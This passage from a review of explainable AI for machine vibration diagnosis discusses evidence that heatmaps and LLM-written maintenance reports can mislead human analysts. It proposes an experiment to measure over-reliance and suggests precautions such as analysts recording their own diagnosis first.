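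The volunteers weren't professional inspectors, and the experimenters planted the system's mistakes. But if vibration analysts behave the same way, a map that highlights the wrong frequency could lead them to dismiss a correct alarm.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found it was quite common for the maps to have no effect on people's performance or even make it worse. Automated measures of a map's quality, including its similarity to the areas people would choose, typically didn't match how useful people found the map in practice. A high IAS therefore doesn't show that a map will help an engineer make better decisions. The review excluded time series, so its results may not apply directly to vibration data.

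Written explanations may carry a greater risk. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study with clinical experts, found that they led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with heatmaps. This matters for vibration because Chen and colleagues' framework uses a language model to turn each diagnosis into a maintenance report. Three evaluators experienced in vibration analysis or machine maintenance rated the technical accuracy of these reports at 4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for reports from the same language model without special training. The evaluation counted recommending further checks despite strong evidence as a flaw, so the preferred reports were also the more decisive ones. In a related study of cutting tools, *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had experienced machining engineers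 rate reports without knowing how they had been written. Neither evaluation measured whether readers would notice a wrong diagnosis.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether plausible relevance maps make vibration analysts accept wrong diagnoses. Mohd Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset*, had already reviewed 35 papers on explaining AI for industrial machines and found very little human involvement and almost no measures of explanation quality.

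In a simple experiment, analysts would receive recordings, each with a classifier's diagnosis, and half the analysts would also see a relevance map for each one. Some diagnoses would be wrong. Some wrong diagnoses should come with a convincing map, and some correct ones with a misplaced map. The researchers would count how often each group overruled the classifier, separately for right and wrong diagnoses.

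As a precaution until someone has done this, analysts can read the spectrum and write down their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's label or map. The software can also show evidence against the classifier's diagnosis, such as the map for the next most likely fault. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they saw reasons it might be incorrect than when they saw only reasons in its favour.
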